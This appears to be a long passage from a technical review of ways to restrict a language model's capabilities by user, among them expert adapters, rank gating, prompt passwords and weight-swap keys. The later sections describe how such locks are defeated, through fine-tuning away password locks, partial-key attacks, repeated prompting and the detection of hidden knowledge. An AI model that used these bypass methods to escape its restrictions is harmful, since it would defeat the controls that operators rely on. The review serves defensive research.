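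1. They train a separate adapter for each domain, using only that domain's data. These adapters are the experts.
2. When a user sends a prompt, a smaller language model turns a sample of it into a list of 768 numbers. The software compares this with a stored list for each domain the user may access.
3. The software runs the experts for the three best matches and combines their predictions, giving more weight to experts that predicted the preceding text well.

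The ranking also favours domains with more training data:

score = similarity + 0.4 × share of the permitted data

A domain with a similarity of 0.70 and half of the permitted data scores 0.90, so it ranks above a domain with a similarity of 0.80 and a tenth of that data, which scores 0.84. The share counts only permitted data, so even the size of a forbidden domain has no effect.

A faster version of the search first sorts the domains into clusters. For each user, it recalculates the centre of each cluster from the permitted domains, but the original sorting uses all the domains. It therefore seems that forbidden data could affect which experts the search compares, which would break the strict definition.

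The team tested the design on two older models, GPT-2 with 50 Reddit communities as domains and OPT with 79 code repositories. They measured perplexity, e raised to the average loss, where lower is better. With every domain permitted, perplexity on the Reddit text was 38% lower than for the public model. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, with no access control, lowered it by 48%. For code, the reductions were 44–62% with access control and about 75% without it. Running three experts in parallel on separate processors increased response time by at most 1.9%.

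*AdapterSwap* (2024) also gives each section of the data its own adapter, which inherits the access category of that data. But the software that picks adapters for a prompt learns from samples of every section, so forbidden data may influence the choice among permitted adapters. Tiwari and colleagues' definition does not allow this influence.

### Experts from separate data owners

In these designs, one organisation can hold all the data. FlexOlmo is instead for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their documents. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then takes a copy and adds a second expert to every layer, initially identical to the public one. The owner trains only this new expert and its entry in the router, using its own data.

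Every owner trains alongside the same frozen public expert, so the new experts can work together without being trained together. In a smaller test with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without this coordinated training.

Each private expert's entry in the router is a list of numbers, r, which starts as a summary of the owner's documents. For a token represented by x, the expert's score is

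score = r · x + b

where b is a negative number that makes the expert less likely to win on text outside its speciality. To build the full router, the developer stacks the entries from all the owners. To remove an owner's contribution, the developer deletes its experts and its entry, with no retraining.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven private collections, including news, mathematics, code and Reddit posts. The finished model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks. Their table of final results shows a smaller gain, from an average of 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24%. The difference may come from how the tasks are weighted.

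FlexOlmo, which keeps the data separate, averaged 47.8 in the four-expert test. A conventional mixture of experts trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and a moderately higher 51.5 with twice as much.

Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This follows from the basic design, but may not hold if the developer uses an optional step they offer, which tunes all the router entries together. In that step, a classifier trained on each owner's private documents picks out similar public ones to use for the tuning. The private data can then slightly influence the other owners' entries, and deleting one expert would not undo that. The step raised the final model's average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, so a developer that needs strict separation could leave it out.

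Authorised users may also be able to recover some of the training text. The team gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and sampled ten continuations of each. With the mathematics expert in place, the model closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model not trained on them.

### When the expert goes but the skill stays

What a user loses when the private experts are off varies widely between tasks, as FlexOlmo's scores show:

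| Task | Public model | Full FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing news articles | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |

A user with only the public model would lose most of the mathematical ability but little of the ability to write news, even though Shi and colleagues had removed news articles from the public training text. However, another language model graded the news task for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, so the score is weak evidence of whether the public model knew the facts in the private articles.

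Removing one expert may reduce the model's capability less than the table suggests, because other experts can partly replace it. For example, an expert trained on educational text scored 13.6 in mathematics by itself, compared with 8.2 for the public model.

Tiwari and colleagues measured this kind of substitution directly by blocking the expert that matched the text under test. Predictions became much worse when only a few other domains were available, but when many were available, the other experts "almost fully" made up for the missing one. The best improvement over the public model, about 40% for Reddit and 63% for Python code, was only 8% and 4% lower, respectively, with the matching expert blocked. This helps a company that wants to protect the contents of certain documents, because permitted data can provide much of the same benefit. But if a developer is trying to withhold virology,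 experts trained on medicine or cell biology may supply much of what the blocked expert would have.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing up a model's parameters is impractical because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general abilities without damaging the model. It proposes steering the model's activations towards content that the user may access. This needs no extra training, but every request still runs through the same parameters, so it isn't a structural gate.

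The objection is strongest for models that nobody designed to be divided. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture of experts that must send all of a document's tokens through a shared pool of experts during pretraining. Groups of experts learn to specialise in subjects without labels, and the full model performs as well as a standard mixture of experts. A developer might be able to mask the group that handles virology, but it would first have to find that group, then test how well the remaining experts diagnose the failing culture.

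## Lowering the rank of a model's weights for each user

GRAM and the private experts place a restricted capability in separate parameters, which the operator can leave out when the model processes a request. Rank gating instead works on the weight matrices a model already has. The operator lowers the rank of some matrices for one user and restores it for the next, so the method could in principle lock what a finished model learned in pretraining.

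*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from the security principle of least privilege. It defines a request's privilege as the internal computation it can reach. The operator can limit this computation from outside the prompt, which makes rank gating a structural gate.

### Keeping the first components of a weight table

Software can rewrite a weight table W as the product of two others, B and A. For example, in a toy layer that turns two numbers into two numbers:

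```
   W          B           A
[2   3]  =  [2   1]  ×  [1   1]
[1   0]     [1  -1]     [0   1]
```

The product is a sum of components, each of which pairs one column of B with one row of A. Suppose the input is (1, 2):

- **First component:** the row (1, 1) gives 1 + 2 = 3, and 3 times the column (2, 1) is (6, 3).
- **Second component:** the row (0, 1) gives 2, and 2 times the column (1, −1) is (2, −2).

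At full privilege the layer adds the two and outputs (8, 1). At level 1 it keeps only the first component and outputs (6, 3). In general, level r keeps the first r components:

W(r) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_r a_r

Here b₁ is the first column of B and a₁ is the first row of A. The table's rank, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, is at most the number of components kept. At level 1, every output of the toy layer is a multiple of (2, 1), so no prompt can make it produce (8, 1).

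This guarantee covers only one table of weights. A transformer layer adds its MLP's output to the layer's input, so information can bypass a table whose rank the operator has lowered. The researchers also left the attention steps at full rank when they tried to suppress academic subjects.

The method comes from work on saving computation. In *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) wanted one model that could run with less computation on a phone with a low battery and at full capacity elsewhere. Halving the calculations in one of their adapted models lowered its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

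Cutting components from an ordinary model ruins its predictions, so the developer has to train the model to work at every level. Each training step runs the model at full rank, R, and at a random lower rank, r, and minimises

e^(−s_R) · L(R) + s_R + e^(−s_r) · L(r) + s_r

L is the loss at each rank. The numbers s_R and s_r, which training adjusts along with the weights, stop the larger losses at low ranks from dominating. For a fixed loss of 4, the best value of e^(−s) is 1/4, and for a loss of 2 it is 1/2. Every level uses the first components, so training tends to put the most widely useful information there.

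### Less privilege, lower scores

Rauba and colleagues first trained three small open models on puzzles whose difficulty they could control. The models had to determine whether brackets balanced, whether one string was longer than another, and whether a string contained a given pattern. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The last column shows the results when the software started at the lowest rank and raised it whenever the model's confidence was low.

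| Puzzle | Full rank (896) | Lowest rank (56) | Rank raised when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 99% | 92% | 94%, average rank 73 |
| Comparing lengths | 99% | 71% | 90%, average rank 223 |
| Finding a pattern | 100% | 78% | 90%, average rank 178 |

Scores fell most on hard puzzles and often stayed high on easy ones, even after large cuts in rank. Llama-3.2-1B still scored 96% to 98% on all three with only 128 of its 2,048 components, so a low rank does not necessarily mean low capability. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect a given rank to match a particular capability.

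Raising the rank when an answer is uncertain would be a poor rule for a lock, although it does give less privilege to easier questions. The anonymous user's question about the failing virus culture is hard, so the software would probably raise the rank for that user. Rauba and colleagues separate choosing the privilege level from enforcing it, and they allow the choice to depend on the user's role. Their experiments based the choice only on the prompt, so they did not test verified authorisation.

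To suppress particular subjects, Rauba and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on about a billion tokens of general text, then lowered the rank of one MLP weight matrix at a time. Most of these reductions had little effect, but a few hurt some subjects more than others. An automated search then combined up to nine reductions. They report combinations that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, without harming the other subjects tested. They call the results "overwhelming evidence" that selective privilege is feasible, but later work makes that hard to accept.

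### Combining restrictions and pooling answers

In that later work, Vanagas and colleagues gave each user a separate setting within one set of weights. Vanagas also worked on *No More, No Less*. Their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers with three MLP tables each, giving 84 control points. Each control point has ten levels, so there are 10^84 possible settings. A gateway identifies the user, and the serving software applies that user's setting during the computation.

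Suppose a model has only three controls, with 10 as the full level. One setting suppresses biology and another suppresses chemistry:

| Control | Biology setting | Chemistry setting | One user under both | Two users who pool answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A user under both restrictions gets the lower level at each control. If two users have one restriction each and share their answers, their combined access should be compared with the higher level at each control. Taking the lower levels gives the meet of the two settings, and taking the higher levels gives their join.

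Vanagas and colleagues prove that a group can do at least as well as its best member on any subject, since it can send each question to that member. They don't prove that the group can do everything a model at the pooled setting could, so testing the pooled setting is cautious. The Qwen settings did badly on this test because most of them lowered different controls, which made three of the four pooled settings the same as the full model.

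This matters when two users are both denied biology but have different settings, because the higher levels might restore what each setting removed. An operator can avoid this by giving everyone who is denied biology the same biology setting as a ceiling. Every member's levels and the pooled levels then stay at or below that ceiling.

With this way of combining settings, a company that restricts four subjects could search for only four settings and build the other combinations by taking the lower levels, with no further training. The complete experiment on Qwen took about 45 hours on a single processor, including 23 hours to adapt the model.

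### Half of the questions kept for the final test

Vanagas and colleagues tried to suppress biology, chemistry and computer security, the three subjects of the WMDP benchmark. They split every set of questions in half before measuring anything. They used one half to search for settings and the other only once, for the final results.

The search rewarded low scores on the restricted subject and heavily penalised losses of more than one percentage point on permitted ones. It gave no credit for pushing a score below 25%, the level of random guessing, because a model can only score reliably below that level if it can still identify the right answer and avoid it. Settings also had to keep perplexity on general text within 1.10 times its original value, which excluded those that suppressed a subject by making the model less fluent overall.

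The software could not try every setting, so it estimated how much each component contributed to the correct answers and measured the most promising changes directly. Choosing controls at random suppressed chemistry 71% as much as this method did and took 2.8 times as many evaluations. Even controls chosen for being the least specific to chemistry lowered the chemistry score by 7.4 points, which suggests that many different reductions in rank damage performance in chemistry.

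On the half used for the search, the chosen settings lowered scores by 7.5 percentage points in biology, 16.0 in chemistry and 3.4 in computer security. The reductions were smaller on the held-out half, as the table shows. The related subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the unrelated ones are philosophy, history, law and economics.

| Setting | Biology | Chemistry | Security | Related subjects | Unrelated subjects | Perplexity |
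|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −3.8 | −4.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 | −2.9 | 1.09× |
| Chemistry | −3.9 | −5.3 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −2.9 | 1.10× |
| Security | −3.8 | −4.9 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.9 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | −6.8 | −6.9 | −1.5 | −2.9 | −6.0 | 1.18× |
| All three | −6.1 | −9.0 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −3.7 | 1.37× |

The full model answered about 65% of the held-out biology questions correctly, and the biology setting reduced this to about 61%. An anonymous user would therefore still have access to roughly nine tenths of the model's advantage over guessing. Vanagas and colleagues define a subject as locked only if the score is within a chosen tolerance of chance, and no sensible tolerance would include a score 36 points above chance. RMU, the unlearning method, brought other models' scores much closer to chance, although fine-tuning easily reversed the effect.

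The settings were also barely selective. The biology setting lowered the chemistry score more than the biology score, and all three settings lowered the biology score by almost the same amount. The biology and chemistry settings appeared to improve the related subjects slightly on the search half, but made them worse on the held-out half.

A different search on Qwen did better, finding a biology setting that lowered the held-out score by 8.0 points, or 20% of the model's lead over guessing. Vanagas and colleagues repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model from another family. The biology score fell by 6.1 points, but the chemistry setting lowered the score by 7.4 points on the half used for the search and raised it by 4.1 points on the held-out half.

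The held-out half corrected errors that this kind of search easily produces. When software compares a very large number of settings on the same questions, the best score is partly due to luck. This is a reason to doubt any claim of selective suppression based on the questions used to find the settings.

### Suppression that lasts and harm that adds up

An operator who combines two restrictions needs to know that the second will not undo the first. Vanagas and colleagues prove that it cannot, provided that turning a control down never raises the score on the restricted subject. Their measurements contradict this assumption, because the score rose by up to 4.3 points in 383 of 2,016 measurements with one control turned down.

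However, the proof relies on the assumption only where settings combine, and there it held fairly well. The team compared a combined setting with one of its component settings 180 times. On the search half, the combination suppressed the restricted subject less in 102 of these comparisons, which suggested that restrictions often interfere with each other. On the held-out half, this happened in only 35, by at most 2.4 points, and none of these reversals was statistically significant. On average, adding a restriction increased suppression by about two to three points.

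The damage to permitted subjects also builds up, and here testing each setting alone can mislead. On a multiple-choice question, the model picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the right answer leads the next best by 1.0, and each of two settings reduces that lead by 0.6:

| Setting | Lead of the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.0 | Correct |
| First setting | 0.4 | Correct |
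| Second setting | 0.4 | Correct |
| Both | −0.2 | Wrong |

If every question had the same lead, each setting alone would not reduce accuracy, but the two together would make the model get every question wrong. The effects on the lead add up, but accuracy depends only on whether the lead is above zero. So no formula based on the accuracy lost under each setting alone can guarantee a useful limit on the accuracy lost when they are combined.

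Vanagas and colleagues found that this effect was small on Qwen and large on SmolLM2. Qwen correctly answered 92 questions in related subjects under the biology setting alone and under the chemistry setting alone, but got three of them wrong when the two settings were combined. On SmolLM2, no single setting changed the score on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

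Combining separately chosen settings also made the model less fluent, and none of the combinations the team built this way stayed within the fluency budget. A single search for a combined setting could meet the budget, but a company that ran a search for every combination would lose much of the convenience of combining settings.

### No acceptable setting for computer security

The search found no setting that suppressed the model's computer security ability while keeping the loss of fluency within the allowed limit. The candidate with the smallest increase in perplexity raised it to 1.12 times its original value and made the model slightly better at the held-out security questions.

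To find out why, the team turned down each of the 84 controls on its own, to each of its nine lower levels. Of these 756 changes, 586 stayed within the budget. The team then measured how much each change reduced the correct answer's lead. At the 90th percentile, the reduction for security was only 36% as large as for biology and chemistry.

Part of the difference came from the full model's poor knowledge of security. It got 43.2% of the security questions right, compared with 67.6% in biology, and a setting can't lower the score on questions the model already gets wrong. Among questions that the full model had answered correctly, security was about as easy to suppress as biology. Chemistry was unusually easy to suppress.

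The result therefore leaves open whether knowledge of security can be separated from general ability. That knowledge may be spread over many tables, or lie in the attention steps, which the controls don't reach. But the method has not provided a usable setting for either model tested, which is a problem for a hospital that wants a model to repair its patient-record software without being able to attack it.

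### Removed or hidden

A model can score lower because it has lost the knowledge, or because the knowledge is still in its activations but no longer affects the answer. Vanagas and colleagues call the first case a gate and the second a filter. Both papers use linear probes to distinguish the two cases.

Rauba and colleagues tested this on the bracket puzzle with Pythia-1B. They told the model to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead. At ranks of 512 and above, its accuracy fell almost to chance, but a probe on the last layer still found the right answer. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe also failed, and the model failed even with an ordinary prompt. They conclude that a low rank removes the ability rather than just hiding it, as a refusal does.

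The contrast with refusal is clear, but the test reduced all the gated tables to 64 components, about 3% of the full rank. It provides little evidence about a setting that lowers the rank of only a few tables and is meant to leave other subjects unaffected.

Vanagas and colleagues tested such settings by training a linear probe on the last layer with the search half and measuring its accuracy on the held-out half. For each setting, they compared the fall in the model's score with the fall in the probe's accuracy. As an example of pure hiding, they also scrambled the full model's four answer letters after the computation had finished, so that it answered wrongly with its activations intact.

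On the held-out half, the gap between the two falls was 13% of the scrambled model's for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for security. The team concludes that, at usable settings, the gates "remove rather than mask", as far as linear probes can detect.

Hiding is hard to detect on this scale when a setting has suppressed so little. Scrambling the letters removes the model's whole lead over guessing, about 40 points in biology, whereas the biology setting lowered its score by 3.8 points. If the setting had merely hidden those 3.8 points, the result would have been at most about 10%. A result of 13% is therefore compatible with hiding alone. Chemistry looks better, since complete hiding would have produced a result of up to about 23%. But the chemistry probe was weak. Even on the full model, it found only 34.3% of the right answers, while the model gave 47.8%. There was no suppression to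 explain in security.

The team also placed a probe after every layer, and the probes could still detect the knowledge after every gate and at the final layer. If a gate had removed it, the probes' accuracy should have dropped at the layers whose tables had been lowered in rank. This result is consistent with the small fall in the model's own scores. At best, the probes show that some of the knowledge missing from the answers was also missing from the activations, while most of the subject remained in both.

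Even a probe that found nothing would be weak evidence, as the experience with RMU showed.

Vanagas and colleagues hoped to detect hiding without looking inside the model. They predicted that suppression that faded when settings were combined would be hiding. Fading and hiding were strongly correlated on the search half (0.88), but on the held-out half the correlation was −0.39 and not significant, and they report that the method failed.

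### What the locks do not cover

Both papers limit their claims. Vanagas and colleagues make claims only about query access, and their guarantees are averages over a chosen set of questions. A setting could reduce the average biology score to chance and still let the model answer the one question an attacker needs. They also leave open the effect of prompts that adapt to the gate.

Rauba and colleagues are less consistent about prompts. They argue that a filter is weak against repeated attempts: if a harmful answer appears with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

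1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. The paper claims that repeated prompting can't recover what a lower privilege has suppressed, but its impact statement concedes that adaptive prompting might. That concession seems right, because the same calculation applies whenever the weakened model still has some chance of giving a good answer. The paper also warns that operators could use privilege levels for hidden censorship or discriminatory access.

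Rank gating doesn't offer non-interference either, because the restricted training text shaped the components that stay on as well as those that are switched off. Vanagas and colleagues describe moving from average-case to worst-case guarantees as an open problem.

A related theorem suggests that perfect separation may be impossible. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) considers users who send a service a processed version of their data, such as a photograph reduced to what face verification requires. It proves that if the correct label is always somewhat uncertain, any version that is useful for the task must also reveal something beyond the task's result. The theorem doesn't specify what is revealed, so it doesn't rule out hiding virology in particular. The proof covers data that users share, and nobody has extended it to models with adjustable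 rank.

Rank gating, like other switches in the serving software, gives no protection once the weights are public, as El Feghali, Patel and colleagues point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026).

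## Secret keys in the prompt and in the arrangement of the weights

Unlike rank gating, a lock that opens with a secret key might protect weights that anyone can download. The developer would publish one set of weights and give the key only to approved users, such as the virology laboratory. Researchers have tried putting the key in the prompt and in the arrangement of the weights.

### A password in the prompt

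In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer restricted questions only when the prompt contains a secret key. The key is ten random tokens, which an authorised user places in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. With medicine as the restricted subject, the pairs were:

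| Question | Key present | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Yes | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Medical | No | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Any other subject | No | Detailed answer | Refusal |

For each pair, training lowers

loss = −ln σ(β · (g_preferred − g_rejected))

Here g is the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of an answer's probability, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both values of g are 0, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training moves g to 10 for the preferred answer and −10 for the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.13.

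The lock worked well on medical questions from an online forum. With the key, a locked 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 92.5 for its answers, as graded by GPT-4, against 91.8 for a copy fine-tuned on the same subject without a lock. The locked model scored 63.9% on the general test MMLU, down from 65.2% for the original. The published accuracy figures imply that, without the key, it answered about one in 200 of the medical questions it should have refused.

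A second experiment locked individual facts. The models first memorised the profiles of 200 invented authors, and the team then restricted 20 of them. Llama 3 had an overall accuracy of 94.75%, but most of the test questions were about unrestricted authors, so a model that refused every restricted question even with the key would have scored 90.91%. The published scores imply that Llama 3 answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions without the key, and the smaller of two Llama 2 models about 69.

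Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys, ten at each of three lengths. They report that the models refused every restricted question, which is hard to reconcile with the answers the models gave without a key. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token keys, so an attacker could not realistically find the right one by random guessing. But the wrong keys in the test were random strings, so the results show little about how the models respond when nine of the ten tokens are right.

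The more serious weakness is that the lock, like refusal, is a learned behaviour that further training can undo. DPO has only taught the model when to answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to remove locks of this kind. A password in the prompt is therefore a poor safeguard for weights that an adversary can retrain.

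An approved user can pass the password to a stranger, even when the model runs on the company's own servers. The company could avoid this by having its software insert the password after login and remove it from everyone else's prompts. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) uses no password. The company identifies the user in its usual way, and its software attaches an adapter to the model for each feature the user is not authorised to use. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for one feature, such as mathematics or writing database queries.

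Combining several of these adapters made the model answer "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt, so He and colleagues limit the combined adapter to the strength of the strongest single one. They report that the model refused all requests for locked features and that the attacks they tried succeeded less than 5% of the time. This is verified authorisation, though it still controls only whether the model refuses. If a fault leaves an adapter off, the feature is unlocked.

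### Rearranging the weights

In June 2026 El Feghali and colleagues moved the key out of the prompt. In their Tiered Language Models (TLMs), the key is a list of parts of the network to swap. Anyone who loads the published weights gets the public model, and someone with the key can make the swaps to turn it into the keyed model, which has the restricted capability.

Suppose a toy model represents a token with a single number and has two layers with one neuron each. The neuron multiplies the number by an incoming weight, adds a bias, replaces any negative result with 0, and multiplies by an outgoing weight. The layer then adds this to the number it received. The two neurons are:

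- P, in the first layer, with an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of 3
- Q, in the second layer, with an incoming weight of 2, a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1

The key is "swap P and Q". For an input of 1, the results are:

| Arrangement | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | P adds 0, giving 1 | Q adds 2, giving 3 | 3 |
| Keyed | Q adds 2, giving 3 | P adds 3, giving 6 | 6 |

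Every weight has kept its value, but P now receives 3 instead of 1, which is enough to activate it. Repeating the swap restores the public model. According to McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the model card for a smaller TLM from the same group, the restored weights match the originals bit for bit.

A real key swaps MLP neurons and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Each swap is between different layers. For a model with 180 million parameters, the key lists 878 neuron swaps and two head swaps, which together cover about 5% of the parameters.

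A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start.

### Training two models in one set of weights

Training has two stages. The first is joint pretraining on public text, in which the software runs the model in both arrangements. The second is private fine-tuning, which teaches the restricted capability to the keyed model. The swappable parameters, those that the key moves, learn differently from the rest:

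| Stage | Swappable parameters (about 5%) | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pretraining | Gradients from the keyed model only | Gradients from both models, weighted equally |
| Private fine-tuning | Gradients from the keyed model on private text, plus a penalty for changing the public model | Frozen |

Pretraining uses the public model's loss to update only the parameters that are not swappable. The public model therefore comes to rely less on the swappable parameters, which fine-tuning will later alter.

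It still contains them, though, and training them on private text could change what it writes. The fine-tuning loss includes a penalty for this:

L = L_private + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

L_private is the keyed model's loss on the private text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a single token, it is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the old probability and q the new one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the public model's probabilities for them move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.09, and multiplying it by the team's β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.009. A smaller β let the keyed model learn more from the private text but changed the public model more.

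The key locks only what the model learns in the second stage. If the pretraining text contains virology papers, both models will learn from them, so the developer still has to filter the restricted subject out of the public data.

### What the keyed models learned

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text, then taught the keyed versions three kinds of private capability.

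Fine-tuning the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish steadily lowered the keyed model's loss on Spanish but did not improve the public model's. Both stayed about as good at English as before.

They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. Within 500 steps, the keyed model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers, rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public model's fell to about 15%. Since the two rates start out equal and add up to about 100%, the judge may have been comparing the two models with each other. In that case, the fall doesn't mean the public model became worse.

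In the third experiment, the 180-million-parameter model memorised biographies of 400 invented people, each giving an age, profession, hobby and salary. The keyed model recalled all of them, while the public model recalled none. This is the clearest of the three results because the details appeared nowhere else in the model's training and the team counted only exact matches.

Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In separate tests on the smaller model, running the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20 reduced the extra computation to about 5%, and the keyed model still learned Spanish almost as well. But the main models ran both arrangements at every step, so nobody has shown that the reduced schedule works at 650 million parameters. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same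 loss.

The experiments provide little evidence about virology capabilities at the level of a commercial model. El Feghali and colleagues chose the three tasks as substitutes because models this small can't demonstrate dangerous capabilities, and they warn that larger models may leak in new ways.

### Attacks on the published weights

An adversary who has downloaded a TLM can retrain it, so the team tested whether fine-tuning would expose the hidden biographies. The attacker had half of the 400 biographies but not the key, and could change every parameter of the public model. After 100 passes through that half, the model recalled all of it and none of the other half. Two models that had never trained on any of the biographies gave the same result.

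The TLM did much better than the unlearned models that Deeb and Roger attacked in a similar way. But this test, like theirs, covers only separate facts, so it gives little evidence about skills. El Feghali and colleagues could have checked whether the public model learned Spanish faster than a model that had never trained on it, but they ran their attacks only on the biographies.

The second attacker knows part of the key. At each of 20 levels, from 5% to 100% of the key, the team drew 100 random subsets of the correct swaps and applied them. Accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. With a key of 880 swaps, an attacker missing 88 of them would still score near zero. However, accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has moved closer to the right answer without yet giving it. An attacker who could detect that might be able to tell good guesses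 from bad ones.

In a third test, the attacker looked for the swappable parameters by their size, because fine-tuning tended to leave them smaller than the rest. About 54% of the units the attacker picked were part of the key, far more than with random picks, since the key covers only 5% of the model. The attacker still didn't know which units to swap with which, but the test assumed that the attacker knew how many units the key contained.

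The lock has far too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all, but this alone does not make it secure. Cryptographers trust a standard cipher because years of public attempts have found no method much better than trying every key. El Feghali and colleagues have no proof that finding the swaps is hard, and they list attacks they did not try, such as a structured search for the swaps or an analysis of the model's activations.

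### Three levels of access

The same method can support several tiers of access. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, each covering a different 5% of the parameters. They then taught it German with the first key applied, Turkish with the first two and Spanish with all three, adding a penalty to protect the languages learned earlier. At each tier, the model learned the new language and retained the previous ones, while the public model's loss on English varied by less than 0.005.

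These tiers are cumulative, so a user with access to Spanish also has German and Turkish. This suits a company with graded clearances, but it suits four separate subjects less well because it allows only five of the 16 possible combinations. The virology laboratory might have to receive cybersecurity too if cybersecurity were on a lower tier. The keys move different parameters, so other combinations may be possible, but the team trained only the cumulative ones.

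### A key does not identify its holder

The developer can check the laboratory's identity before sending the key, but after that the swaps work for anyone who makes them, including a thief or a former employee. Every user at one tier needs the same key, so the developer can't tell from a leaked copy who leaked it. If an authorised user published the rearranged weights, anyone could work out the key by comparing them with the public ones.

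The developer can't cancel a leaked key, because the published weights are out of its control. It can train another model with another key, but this means pretraining again, and the leaked key will still unlock the old model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes its own models, calls release irreversible. It points out that a provider that hosts the weights and lets customers fine-tune them there can monitor use and revoke access.

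In return, the laboratory can run the model on its own computers without sending unpublished results to anyone. A hospital with patient records might value this privacy even more. However, this privacy also prevents the developer from noticing misuse.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes what a lock would need to let people run a model locally while its owner keeps control. For each input, the user sends the owner a short code computed from it and gets back a permission token that works for that input only. The owner could cut off a dishonest laboratory by issuing it no more tokens. The token check has to be so entangled with the useful computation that removing it takes about as much effort as training the model again. Otherwise, someone with the weights could delete the check and use the model without tokens.

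They prove that such a lock is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the type of model concerned. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large programs that do the same thing. They expect the full design to take years of research. Their practical version, OML 1.0, hides fingerprints in the model and relies on catching and penalising unauthorised use afterwards, which would be too late to stop someone building a biological weapon.

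Even the ideal lock has a limit. With unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, an attacker can always build a copy of the model from those answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many answers would be enough:

N ≥ C · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error makes the number up to four times as large. An owner who wants to prevent copying therefore has to limit how many tokens each user receives.

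### Withholding or encrypting a module

A developer could instead put the restricted capability in a separate module, such as a LoRA adapter trained on a filtered base model, and leave that module out of the public release. An attacker with only the public weights would then have no hidden virology knowledge to extract. A TLM's published weights, by contrast, contain the private knowledge, which stays protected only while nobody finds the right arrangement. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) similarly builds access control from small sets of added parameters and tests it on four datasets, including WMDP.

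*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a model that is unusable without a chosen subset of its weights, which the owner withholds as a key. The owner makes all later updates within that subset. This protects a product from unlicensed use, but because it locks the whole model, it does not help a developer that wants to block only virology for anonymous users.

The drawback of a module is its size. El Feghali and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter with 1% of the model's parameters learned Spanish about as well as their keyed model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they estimate that such an adapter would take up 1.9 gigabytes and a key 266 kilobytes. They also object that serving many adapters complicates the software, and that withholding parameters goes against the purpose of open release because outside researchers can't study what they don't have.

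The saving is small relative to the model. A model of that size takes up about 200 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a laboratory that has downloaded it can presumably download another two. The developer could also encrypt the adapter with a standard cipher and publish it next to the model. It would then need to send the laboratory only a 32-byte key, which is much shorter than the list of swaps. The public download would be larger, but the secrecy of the adapter would rest on well-studied cryptography.

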